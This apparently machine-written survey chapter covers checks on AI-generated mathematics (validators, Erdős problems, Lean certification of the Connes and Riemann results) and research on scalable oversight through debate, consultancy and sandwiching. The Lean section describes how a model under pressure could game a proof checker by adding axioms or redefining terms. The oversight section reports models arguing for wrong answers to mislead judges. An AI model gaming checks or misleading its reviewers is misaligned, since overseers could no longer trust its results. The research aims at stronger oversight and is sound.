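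## Mathematics as a test of the whole pipeline

Computer checking keeps a proof from being accepted just because it sounds convincing, but most AI-written mathematics is still presented to people in ordinary prose. Three teams have used AI validators to screen such answers to problems that had no answer key, and then had people judge the ones that passed.

### What people found among the passed answers

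Nie and colleagues ran the standard UQ validator on models' answers to 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The validator passed 144 answers. Experts or the people who had asked the questions checked 91 of these and found ten correct, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers relied on invented references. On 25 questions that had attracted unusual interest on the sites, the validator passed four answers, and the three that experts checked were all wrong.

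Only 11% of the checked answers were correct, whereas the same validator had reached a precision of 31% on exam questions with known answers. The validator's error rates may not have changed, because its precision would fall to 11% if about 4% of the answers it judged were correct, compared with 13% in the exam test.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe a larger screening at Google. Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, the team gave Aletheia, an AI agent with a built-in validator, the 700 problems that the site still marked as open.

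| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the validator | 212 |
| Solutions that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct solutions | 63 |
| Correct solutions to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new results | 5 |

Mathematicians, most of them from other specialties, first went through the 212 solutions quickly and narrowed them to 27 candidates for specialists to review. In the final count, 137 of the 200 gradable solutions were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct proofs, but not of the intended problem. Some problems had become trivial because a condition was left out when they were copied to the site. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because it had not been given the site's conventions. In one case, Erdős-75, Aletheia solved the problem as Erdős wrote it and the site accurately copied it,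 but Erdős's own wording was faulty.

Only five of the 13 remaining solutions appeared to be new. Two of them solved a whole problem and three solved part of one, and the specialists thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. For another five problems, Aletheia found that someone had already published a solution, and for the other three it produced a proof that people later found in the literature. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled one of these problems, Erdős-1089, though the paper's authors seemed unaware of the connection.

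The team spent longer finding earlier solutions and working out what Erdős had meant than checking the proofs. The number of apparently new results was once nine, and it fell because the team found earlier solutions, not because anyone found a mistake in a proof. People went through about 42 solutions that the validator had passed for each new result. The review-cost formula counts only readings, so it would miss much of the team's work.

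The third test went much better. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked seven experts or groups of experts for research problems they believed nobody had solved, and collected 18 projects, some with several problems each. Their system, QED, wrote 214 candidate proofs with GPT-5.5. Its verifier passed 17, and the experts accepted all of them. Counting runs with other models, QED solved five projects for roughly $50 to $1,000 each, and the experts compared three of the results with work in established specialist journals.

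### Why the three rates differ

| | UQ | Erdős problems | QED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that passed | 144 | 212 | 17 |
| Passed answers that people judged | 91 | 200 | 17 |
| Correct | 10 (11%) | 63 (32%) | 17 (100%) |
| Correct and as intended | not reported separately | 13 (6.5%) | 17 (100%) |

Part of the difference comes from the questions. QED's problems came from people who could say exactly what they meant and knew the surrounding literature. The Erdős problems came from a list on which "open" means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. Many UQ questions were about other subjects, and the validator had no way to look anything up.

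QED also checks for the errors that went undetected elsewhere. The verifier first compares the claim a proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, and fails the proof if it adds an assumption or covers only a special case. It then looks up every citation to check that the source exists, that it contains the exact theorem, and that the theorem's conditions hold. It checks the argument step by step last. An and colleagues found that a high percentage of the citations strong models produced without this check were invented or misquoted.

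The validators also ran on different models, o3 for UQ and the much newer GPT-5.5 for QED. QED used the same model for its prover and verifier, which usually makes a validator too lenient. An and colleagues saw this leniency in early versions. The final system separated the two jobs and showed the verifier only the problem and the finished proof.

A perfect score on 17 proofs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 16% of passed proofs being wrong. Even that limit assumes 17 independent tests, and the system solved only five projects, so several of the proofs were probably attempts at the same or related problems. QED is still good evidence that a pass can be a strong sign of correctness on well-posed problems. But An and colleagues give no FNR, so there is little evidence of how many discoveries such a strict verifier loses, and it may have rejected good proofs among the other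 197.

### Why 13 of 700 is not a success rate

Aletheia answered the intended question on 13 of the 700 problems, or 1.9%, but this figure doesn't measure how often it can solve an open problem, because people never graded the 488 answers that the validator rejected. The validator passed 63 technically correct solutions. If its FNR was 20%, it rejected about 16 more, and nobody knows how many of those answered the intended question.

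Eight of the 13 problems in the numerator already had solutions. Counting only the five new results would give 0.7%, but three of those were partial. The denominator includes problems whose published wording was wrong, and a system that correctly solves one of these as written gets no credit. The problems also range from graduate exercises to questions that specialists have failed to solve for decades, so the percentage depends on which ones were on the list in December 2025.

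To measure a success rate, someone has to fix the problems in advance, attempt each one under the same conditions, and check every attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 Erdős conjectures that Bloom chose as especially interesting and hard. Each of five AI systems had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two of the 68 (3%), and the others succeeded on none. These scores count every attempt, so they don't leave out rejected answers that nobody read. They may still understate the systems' mathematical ability, because a model can find the right argument and fail to write it in Lean.

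Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, complain that most announcements of AI results offer "a numerator without a denominator". Feng and colleagues at Google still deserve some credit for publishing their failures too, so readers can see how much work the 13 solutions took.

### Errors in papers whose results survive

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. For this test, they used frontier models instead of the deliberately weak ones from their benchmarks. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

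The result is impressive for quality control, but it also shows that "valid" and "invalid" are awkward labels for research. A validator that rejected every proof containing a real mistake would have rejected all 11 papers, and a team searching for discoveries would have lost 11 good results. Human referees avoid this by asking for revisions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how referees in the second round of First Proof could request minor or major changes instead of rejecting a flawed proof. The refereeing took thirty experts for 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one, and the organisers would have to repeat this for every new AI system.

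Nie and colleagues don't say how many objections the experts had to dismiss to confirm these mistakes, so the test's precision can't be calculated. Their other cases are also successes, reported without a count of failures. OSVerify found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem more than 50 years old, after human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. Paired with a system that writes proofs, it also accepted solutions to three open questions connected with the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, and experts then confirmed all three solutions.

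### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean removes much of this uncertainty. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The kernel either accepts the proof or doesn't, unlike an AI validator, whose verdict has an error rate.

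A model under pressure to succeed may still look for a way around the rules. It could add an axiom that assumes the result, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. A person supplies a trusted copy of the statement, and Comparator accepts a submission only if it meets these conditions:

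- It proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions underneath.
- It uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.
- The kernel accepts the whole proof again from scratch.

The trusted copy depends on human judgment. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it gives 0 if the true answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who formalizes "if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*" without noticing this has written a false statement, although the intended one is true. The same mistake could also turn a hard conjecture into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of the easy one.

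Even very careful people make such slips. Maher Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the project that formalized the Kepler conjecture, on how densely equal spheres can fill space. Inside a ball of radius *r*, the density of a packing should be at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The two versions differ only in the order of two phrases:

- *Intended: there is one constant c that works for every packing.*
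- *As written: for every packing, there is some constant c.*

The second is a weaker claim, and no amount of checking the proof would reveal the difference.

Sometimes the theorem formalized in Lean isn't meant to be the paper's main result. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been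 checked.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or valuable. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification would not have helped with either of their main difficulties, which were flawed problem statements and earlier solutions in the literature.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 show how hard a short statement can be to audit. The statements were far shorter than the proofs, but they relied on 218 definitions written for this release. Kallel and El Louadi counted three in the statement of a Ramsey theory result and 60 in one about spherical codes. The whole development was labelled "agent-reviewed" in the project's records, which suggests that an AI, not a specialist, had checked what the statements meant.

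The fourth result was a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens if the groups meet two conditions, ICC and property (T). To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI's model had to produce two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

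A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared the next day. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (梦晨, 2026) reports that Nielsen traced the objects through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups meets neither condition. Nielsen offered three possible explanations: the code's version of property (T) might differ from the standard one, the proof might cover only part of the group, or the group in the code might not be the one in OpenAI's written description.

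Only the first explanation would rescue the conjecture. If the theorem is about a whole group, the kernel won't accept a proof that covers only part of the group. If the written description is wrong, the Lean theorem still guarantees that two suitable groups exist, even if they don't match the description. Kallel and El Louadi argue that an auditor can't settle this kind of dispute by reading the statement alone. That seems too pessimistic here, because the theorem includes the disputed conditions. Unless Lean has a bug, the remaining question is whether the statement's 22 local definitions match what specialists mean by those terms.

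Those definitions look sound so far. Kallel and El Louadi found that the code defines ICC in the standard way, but they flagged its definition of property (T), which tests the group only on spaces up to a certain size. This restriction appears harmless for the countable groups relevant here, because spaces of that size are enough to detect any failure.

The argument continued anyway. By 28 August, a mathematician at OpenAI had rebutted the critique, others had pointed out an apparent error in its group theory, and people were asking whether its author's institution existed beyond a website. Some participants asked language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi saw no sign that a specialist had read the 223-line statement and publicly explained what it meant. On 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing the abstract in which Nielsen calls the disproof invalid and the conjecture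 open.

The balance of evidence now favours the counterexample. MathWorld, an online reference work, cites OpenAI's result and treats it as established. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, from Anthropic, gives a second construction and describes its two groups explicitly, using integer matrices. Agreement between AI models is weak evidence by itself because the models share errors, but a specialist can check an explicit pair of groups. No independent expert seems to have published an audit of OpenAI's definitions yet.

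### What people had to read for the Riemann hypothesis

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from Claude and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, more than 400 times as long as the code for the Connes counterexample. The maintainers of Lean's tools and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day.

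| | Connes counterexample | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lean code | 37,000 lines | 17 million lines |
| Main statement | 223 lines, 22 local definitions | already in Mathlib |
| Recorded review of the statement | AI agent | experts in Lean and number theory |
| Outcome | weeks of dispute | certified the next day |

Nobody had to read the proof, so its size hardly mattered. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) bases its certification on four points that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Software can settle the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, two independent tools matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

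In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) had Claude Code run checks covering 175,187 files. One independent kernel checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Claude Code started the checking programs, but the programs produced the verdicts, and anyone could run them again. Using several kernels also guards against mistakes in Lean, whose own kernel had recently needed a fix for a bug that could let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

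That left the statement. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. In words, Mathlib's version says:

*if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½*

It also excludes *s* = 1, where the usual zeta function has no value but Lean has to assign one. To trust the statement, a reader must also trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement well before the proof existed. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used the same body of definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

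Alpöge's release also proved the hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib had no ready-made statement for these. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the statements come to twenty-odd lines, and the three about Dirichlet L-functions were written for the release. The page tests those three by removing one condition at a time to see what goes wrong. Two of them cover only points whose real part is strictly greater than zero. If they also covered points whose real part is exactly zero, they would include zeros of these functions that fall outside the hypothesis, and the statements would be false. A careful reader therefore still had to check the inequality sign after the kernel had checked the proof.

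People can be sure of the theorem without understanding why it is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no written proof because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the day of the release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo's proof was much shorter, but it was riskier to believe because it had no Lean certificate.

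The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in some respects. Everyone already knew the result mattered, experts had vetted the main statement in advance, and dozens of people set aside other work to help. Few of OpenAI's 722 papers will get that much attention. According to Xena's post, a month after their release nobody had yet run the recommended tests on them systematically.

### Can software check what a statement means?

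Kallel and El Louadi argue that a computer can't, even in principle, check on its own that a formal statement matches an informal question. The computer can only compare formal things, so someone must first write the question formally. But then they need to know whether that version matches the question, which is the original problem. However many formal versions they add, a person eventually has to judge that one of them means what they had in mind.

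This argument works well for proof, since no kernel can certify that a statement captures an idea. A language model might still be able to judge the match, because it can read the informal question directly. Its verdict would carry no guarantee, but neither does an expert's, as the sphere-packing example shows. Such a model would be another validator, so a team could measure its FNR and true rejection rate on statements that experts had already judged, including some with planted errors.

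Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for any computer program whether it will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for all programs, so if the argument is right, no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text either. But this result doesn't give an error rate for ordinary texts. Programmers routinely show that particular programs stop, and a translator that fails on some contrived texts may likewise handle nearly every real conjecture.

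Bastounis and colleagues also give examples of mistranslation, including OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. They say the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This mismatch is a good reason not to treat the Lean code as a check of the written argument. It doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, as long as the theorem is stated correctly, because a theorem needs only one correct proof.

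For now, AI is better at drafting formal statements than at certifying them. Bloom and Adamczewski had software formalize 18 of their 68 conjectures, and Bloom then reviewed each one. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) say in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey Tao co-wrote, that a model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source may reduce the work of reviewing but doesn't establish that the two are equivalent. 梦晨 mentions an audit that shows why review is needed. It produced 4,833 findings across five widely used collections of Lean problems, including false statements and theorems that were only vacuously true.

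Software and simple tests can make formal statements easier to review, but a person still has to read them. Software can translate a formal statement back into plain language. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) does this so that students who can't read Lean can see how the system formalized their proofs. The translation may contain errors too, so a second, independent one is useful. A person can also try to prove in Lean simple facts that should follow from a new definition. For example, a proof that 1 is prime would reveal an error in the definition of "prime" without anyone having to read it closely.

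The most effective remedy so far is to check a definition once and reuse it many times. This is largely why the Riemann proof could be certified in a day. Kallel and El Louadi recommend the same approach, and the Connes dispute shows what can go wrong otherwise. The approach depends on the quality of the library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing mathematics in Lean on a large scale, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

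The supply of people who can audit statements may also be less fixed over the next few years than Kallel and El Louadi assume. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians with access to a frontier model can now formalize their own papers. They know what their theorems were supposed to say, and that knowledge was scarce in the Connes dispute.

But some questions have no settled meaning for software or an expert to recover. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers, where "density" has several technical definitions. An AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. All three versions are faithful to what Erdős wrote. Bloom's website now lists the problem as solved, based on a judgment about which question people wanted answered.

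## Whether assisted reviewers can check systems more capable than themselves

The proof assistant Lean can verify a proof that nobody could read, but no similar formal check exists for a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis. A person has to judge these, and more reading time may not help if the system that wrote them knows more than any available reviewer. Researchers on scalable oversight want to use AI to help reviewers judge such answers. Their main proposals date from 2018, and most of the experiments came several years later.

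### Proposals that rely on an assisted judge

In **debate**, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. If so, a model trained to win debates would learn to argue for the truth. Suppose one model says a contract is void because nobody signed it. The other only has to point to the page with the signature, which the judge can then check.

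A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers train other models to score well on it. **Recursive reward modelling** uses this method to train assistants in stages. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge, such as finding flaws in short answers. They then use its comments to help them judge a harder task, and train a stronger model on those judgments. That model can assist with an even harder task, and CriticGPT amounts to one step in this process.

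**Iterated amplification** splits a hard question into easier ones. Copies of a model answer the parts, a person combines the results, and developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model can handle harder parts in the next round. Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 project that applied a similar idea to summaries of whole books.

In other proposals, a weaker model that developers trust does the judging. It can label answers that a stronger model learns from, or check a slightly stronger model, which then checks the next one up. A trusted model can also help a person judge instead of replacing them.

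*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Everyday use usually involves no opposing model or chain of assistants. Researchers call this arrangement **consultancy**. A single model argues for an answer, and the judge can question only that model. Experiments on debate usually use consultancy as the baseline.

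### Sandwiching

If a system knows more than everyone, nobody can tell whether a way of supervising it worked. **Sandwiching**, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a model whose ability lies between those of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable answers from it. Experts, who know more than the model, take no part until the end, when they mark the results.

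Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, give the example of medical advice. People with no medical training would try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical book. Doctors would then grade the advice. If the same method succeeded on the first attempt in many fields, people would have some reason to trust it where no expert exists.

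The method can't fully reproduce the problem of checking a more capable system. A model that doctors can still correct may make mistakes that are simpler and less well hidden than those of a model more capable than the doctors.

### The argument and its premises

The case for assisted oversight rests on four premises:

- Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
- The assistant's errors differ from the generator's.
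- People can use the assistant's help without simply deferring to it.
- All this still holds as the gap between people and AI grows.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. The experiments on validators showed that checking is much easier for Sudoku but only slightly easier for questions of knowledge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one from scratch.

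Supporters of debate can reply that the judge doesn't have to check the whole answer. If two models disagree about a calculation with 300 steps, they can narrow the dispute to a single step, and the judge checks that one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that theoretical work has shown that much more limited judges can accurately supervise quite complex tasks through debate. The theory assumes that training has already brought the debaters to their best strategies, and disputes over real questions can't always be narrowed to a single step. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that both sides' best arguments might be too complex for the judge to follow. They hope that a judge in that position would at least report being unsure.

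Models tend to make the same mistakes, and in many debates both sides are copies of one model, so the premise about different errors is open to objection. Debate partly addresses this by assigning one copy to attack the answer. A model that would approve an answer when asked for a verdict may still find the flaw when it has to argue against it. But debate can't supply knowledge that neither copy has. If neither knows that a regulator withdrew a drug last year, the judge won't learn it from the debate.

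The other two premises concern how people behave and how the results change with stronger models, so they depend much more on experiments.

### A first success with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest kind of help, a conversation with a language model. They used human reviewers hired through a data-labelling company. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories from QuALITY in five minutes each, too little time to read the story. Answers were checked against an answer key instead of by experts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

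| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Individuals using the model scored about ten points above its best result on both tests. They worked out sensible ways to question it. Some asked for single facts before asking about the whole problem, or restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

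The study had only five people in each group. The researchers also excluded the best performer in each, who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible when supervising a superhuman system. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

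The assisted reviewers' overconfidence is more worrying. When the group's vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

### Debate before human judges

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY stories, but their judges couldn't read them. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge asked questions and decided when to end the debate. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, standing in for future AI systems. In the consultancy version, a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time.

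In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. The judges were 21 people who had passed a training and selection phase, and the researchers also tried language models as judges. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

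| Study | Judges | Debaters or consultants | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, except when GPT-4 did the arguing in 2023. Debate had little to add in that case because judges could usually tell when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer. They chose the wrong answer 13% of the time when GPT-4 argued for it as a consultant, compared with 40% when a human consultant did.

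The judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled experts would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so a better debater might have won. In 52% of the mistaken human consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better liar would make that harder. Khan and colleagues found this pattern with model judges, which became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive and less accurate as consultants did.

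With debate, the human judges in that experiment scored 88%, close to the score of at least 89% for people with access to the story. But the judges were at a disadvantage only because the story was withheld from them. They could have understood it, whereas a reviewer may have every page of a difficult proof and still be unable to follow it. Jain and colleagues summarise the earlier work on debate as showing a benefit only when the debaters have knowledge that the judge lacks.

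Judges of fictional stories also start without an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about which people often already have one. Debate again did better than consultancy, but human judges reached only 70.1% accuracy. Language models told to judge as particular kinds of people scored significantly higher than the real people, so tests with simulated judges may overstate how well a method works.

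### Debate before weaker models

Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with language models, mostly weaker than the debaters. The models judged 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, programming, science and reading. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when only the debaters had seen a source text, but had little or no benefit on the other tasks, where judge and debaters had the same information.

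That second comparison is closer to the real problem because it tests a gap in ability. Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They suggest that the results may be weak because developers train models to answer questions rather than judge arguments, so a model trained as a judge might do better.

In a more realistic setup, called **open consultancy**, the model picked the answer it would defend. Judges believed the model as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, so they were no use for catching errors, and training on their verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. When a second model argued the opposite side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers (true rejections) and a few more of the right ones (false rejections).

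### Teams of people and AI

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Working together usually improved the result when the people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better.

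A reviewer of a more capable system is in the second position, so this counts against the premise that people can use help well. The evidence against that premise is weaker for recent systems, since the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

Average accuracy can also hide how well reviewers do when the AI is wrong, which is important for oversight. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten good answers and catches eight bad ones lowers the team's accuracy, but catching those eight may be worth the ten wrong rejections if a bad answer could do serious harm.

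### Recchia's first study: questioning the model

Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. The researchers chose questions that most participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge, and arranged for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to be right on three of each person's four questions. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

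Participants first gave their own answer, then questioned the model and answered again. The instructions included tricks that had worked for Bowman's participants, such as restarting the conversation. Half the people also read the model's arguments for each option before they began, which made the exercise resemble a very short debate.

With assistance, reviewers' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so reviewers would have done better by copying its answers.

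| | Questions | Participants right | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 576 | about 473 | 576 |
| Model wrong | 192 | 72 | 0 |
| Total | 768 | about 545 | 576 |

Participants caught 72 of the model's 192 errors but also rejected about 103 correct answers, which makes them a weak filter, though clearly better than chance. The researchers read the conversations from the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and supported the correct answer, so the person may not have detected the error independently. In 40, people had exposed contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. The other 12 included slips and lucky guesses.

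Arguments for both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. They did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The result fits what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges. A similar two-sided display had no effect in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, so how the arguments are presented may matter. A bonus for good questioning had no measurable effect here.

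### The second study: twenty minutes of research

The participants in that study spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a longer experiment with 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and argument by GPT-4, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

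Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and the list included a suggestion to look up both. That suggestion addressed the exact difference between the options, but experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions overall would be useful to a non-expert.

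The suggestions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, against 74% for those who saw only GPT-4's answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with suggestions did significantly worse, 72% against 74%. The disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, which had better instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to **confirmation bias**, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks three of them and finds them correct may trust the conclusion, even though it depends on a fourth statement they haven't checked.

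Ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. If their errors had been unrelated to GPT-4's, the person, GPT-4 or both would have been right on about 93% of the questions, so combining their answers could have improved accuracy a lot. The people who saw GPT-4's answer achieved almost none of that improvement.

Individual scores varied three times as much in this group as among the people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Its best two members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others, and its worst two scored 50% and 58%. One would expect this if the AI's answer pulled everyone towards its own score of 75%, helping poor researchers and holding back good ones. But ten people are too few to be sure, and they weren't assigned at random.

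Hiding the AI's answer until people have done their own research is the natural remedy, but it won't always work because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, reviewers may guess the answer. Someone checking whether a highly capable system is safe probably already expects its answer to be yes, and may half believe it before seeing any evidence.

### A second look at Bowman's result

Recchia's participants did worse than the model, whereas Bowman's had done ten points better than the model. The difference may be due to what people already knew. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55. A model gets 60 right. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, where it is right 60% of the time, they score 76. These scores are close to Bowman's on MMLU, and the person reaches 76 without judging any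 arguments.

Bowman's data offer some support for this explanation. On MMLU, people sent the model more messages before an incorrect answer (5.6 on average) than before a correct one (4.5). Recchia and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in a second set of Bowman's data. However, the counts are only indirect evidence, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people used. The pattern also did not appear on QuALITY, where people could check the model's claims against the story, and part of the gain there may well have come from real checking.

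If the explanation is right, the MMLU gain will disappear once the model also knows the 40 answers that the person knows, because copying the model on the rest will then give 60, the same score the model gets alone. Recchia's questions came close to that situation, since most participants knew little about Lojban or evidence law.

### Human reviewers in 2026

Experiments with newer models and real people had similar results. The suggestions that Xu and colleagues showed people helped mainly when GPT-5-mini was right. They also made people less useful as a second opinion. On the 122 items where the model was least confident, someone who always chose correctly between the model's answer and the majority answer of unassisted people would have been right 53.3% of the time. This maximum was lower when people had either kind of help, probably because their answers had become more like the model's.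 But when individual answers were used instead of the majority's, showing two suggestions gave the highest maximum.

The DeepFact experiment is the best recent evidence that people can use AI help without deferring to it, because when its reviewers disagreed with the validator, they did better than they would have by always deferring. But the reviewers were specialists in the subject, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do with an AI that had more expertise than they did.

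Most of the other people in these experiments were online workers with no training in the subject. Better reviewers might defer less, but testing them would require a stronger model, because reviewers in a sandwiching experiment must know less than the AI.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

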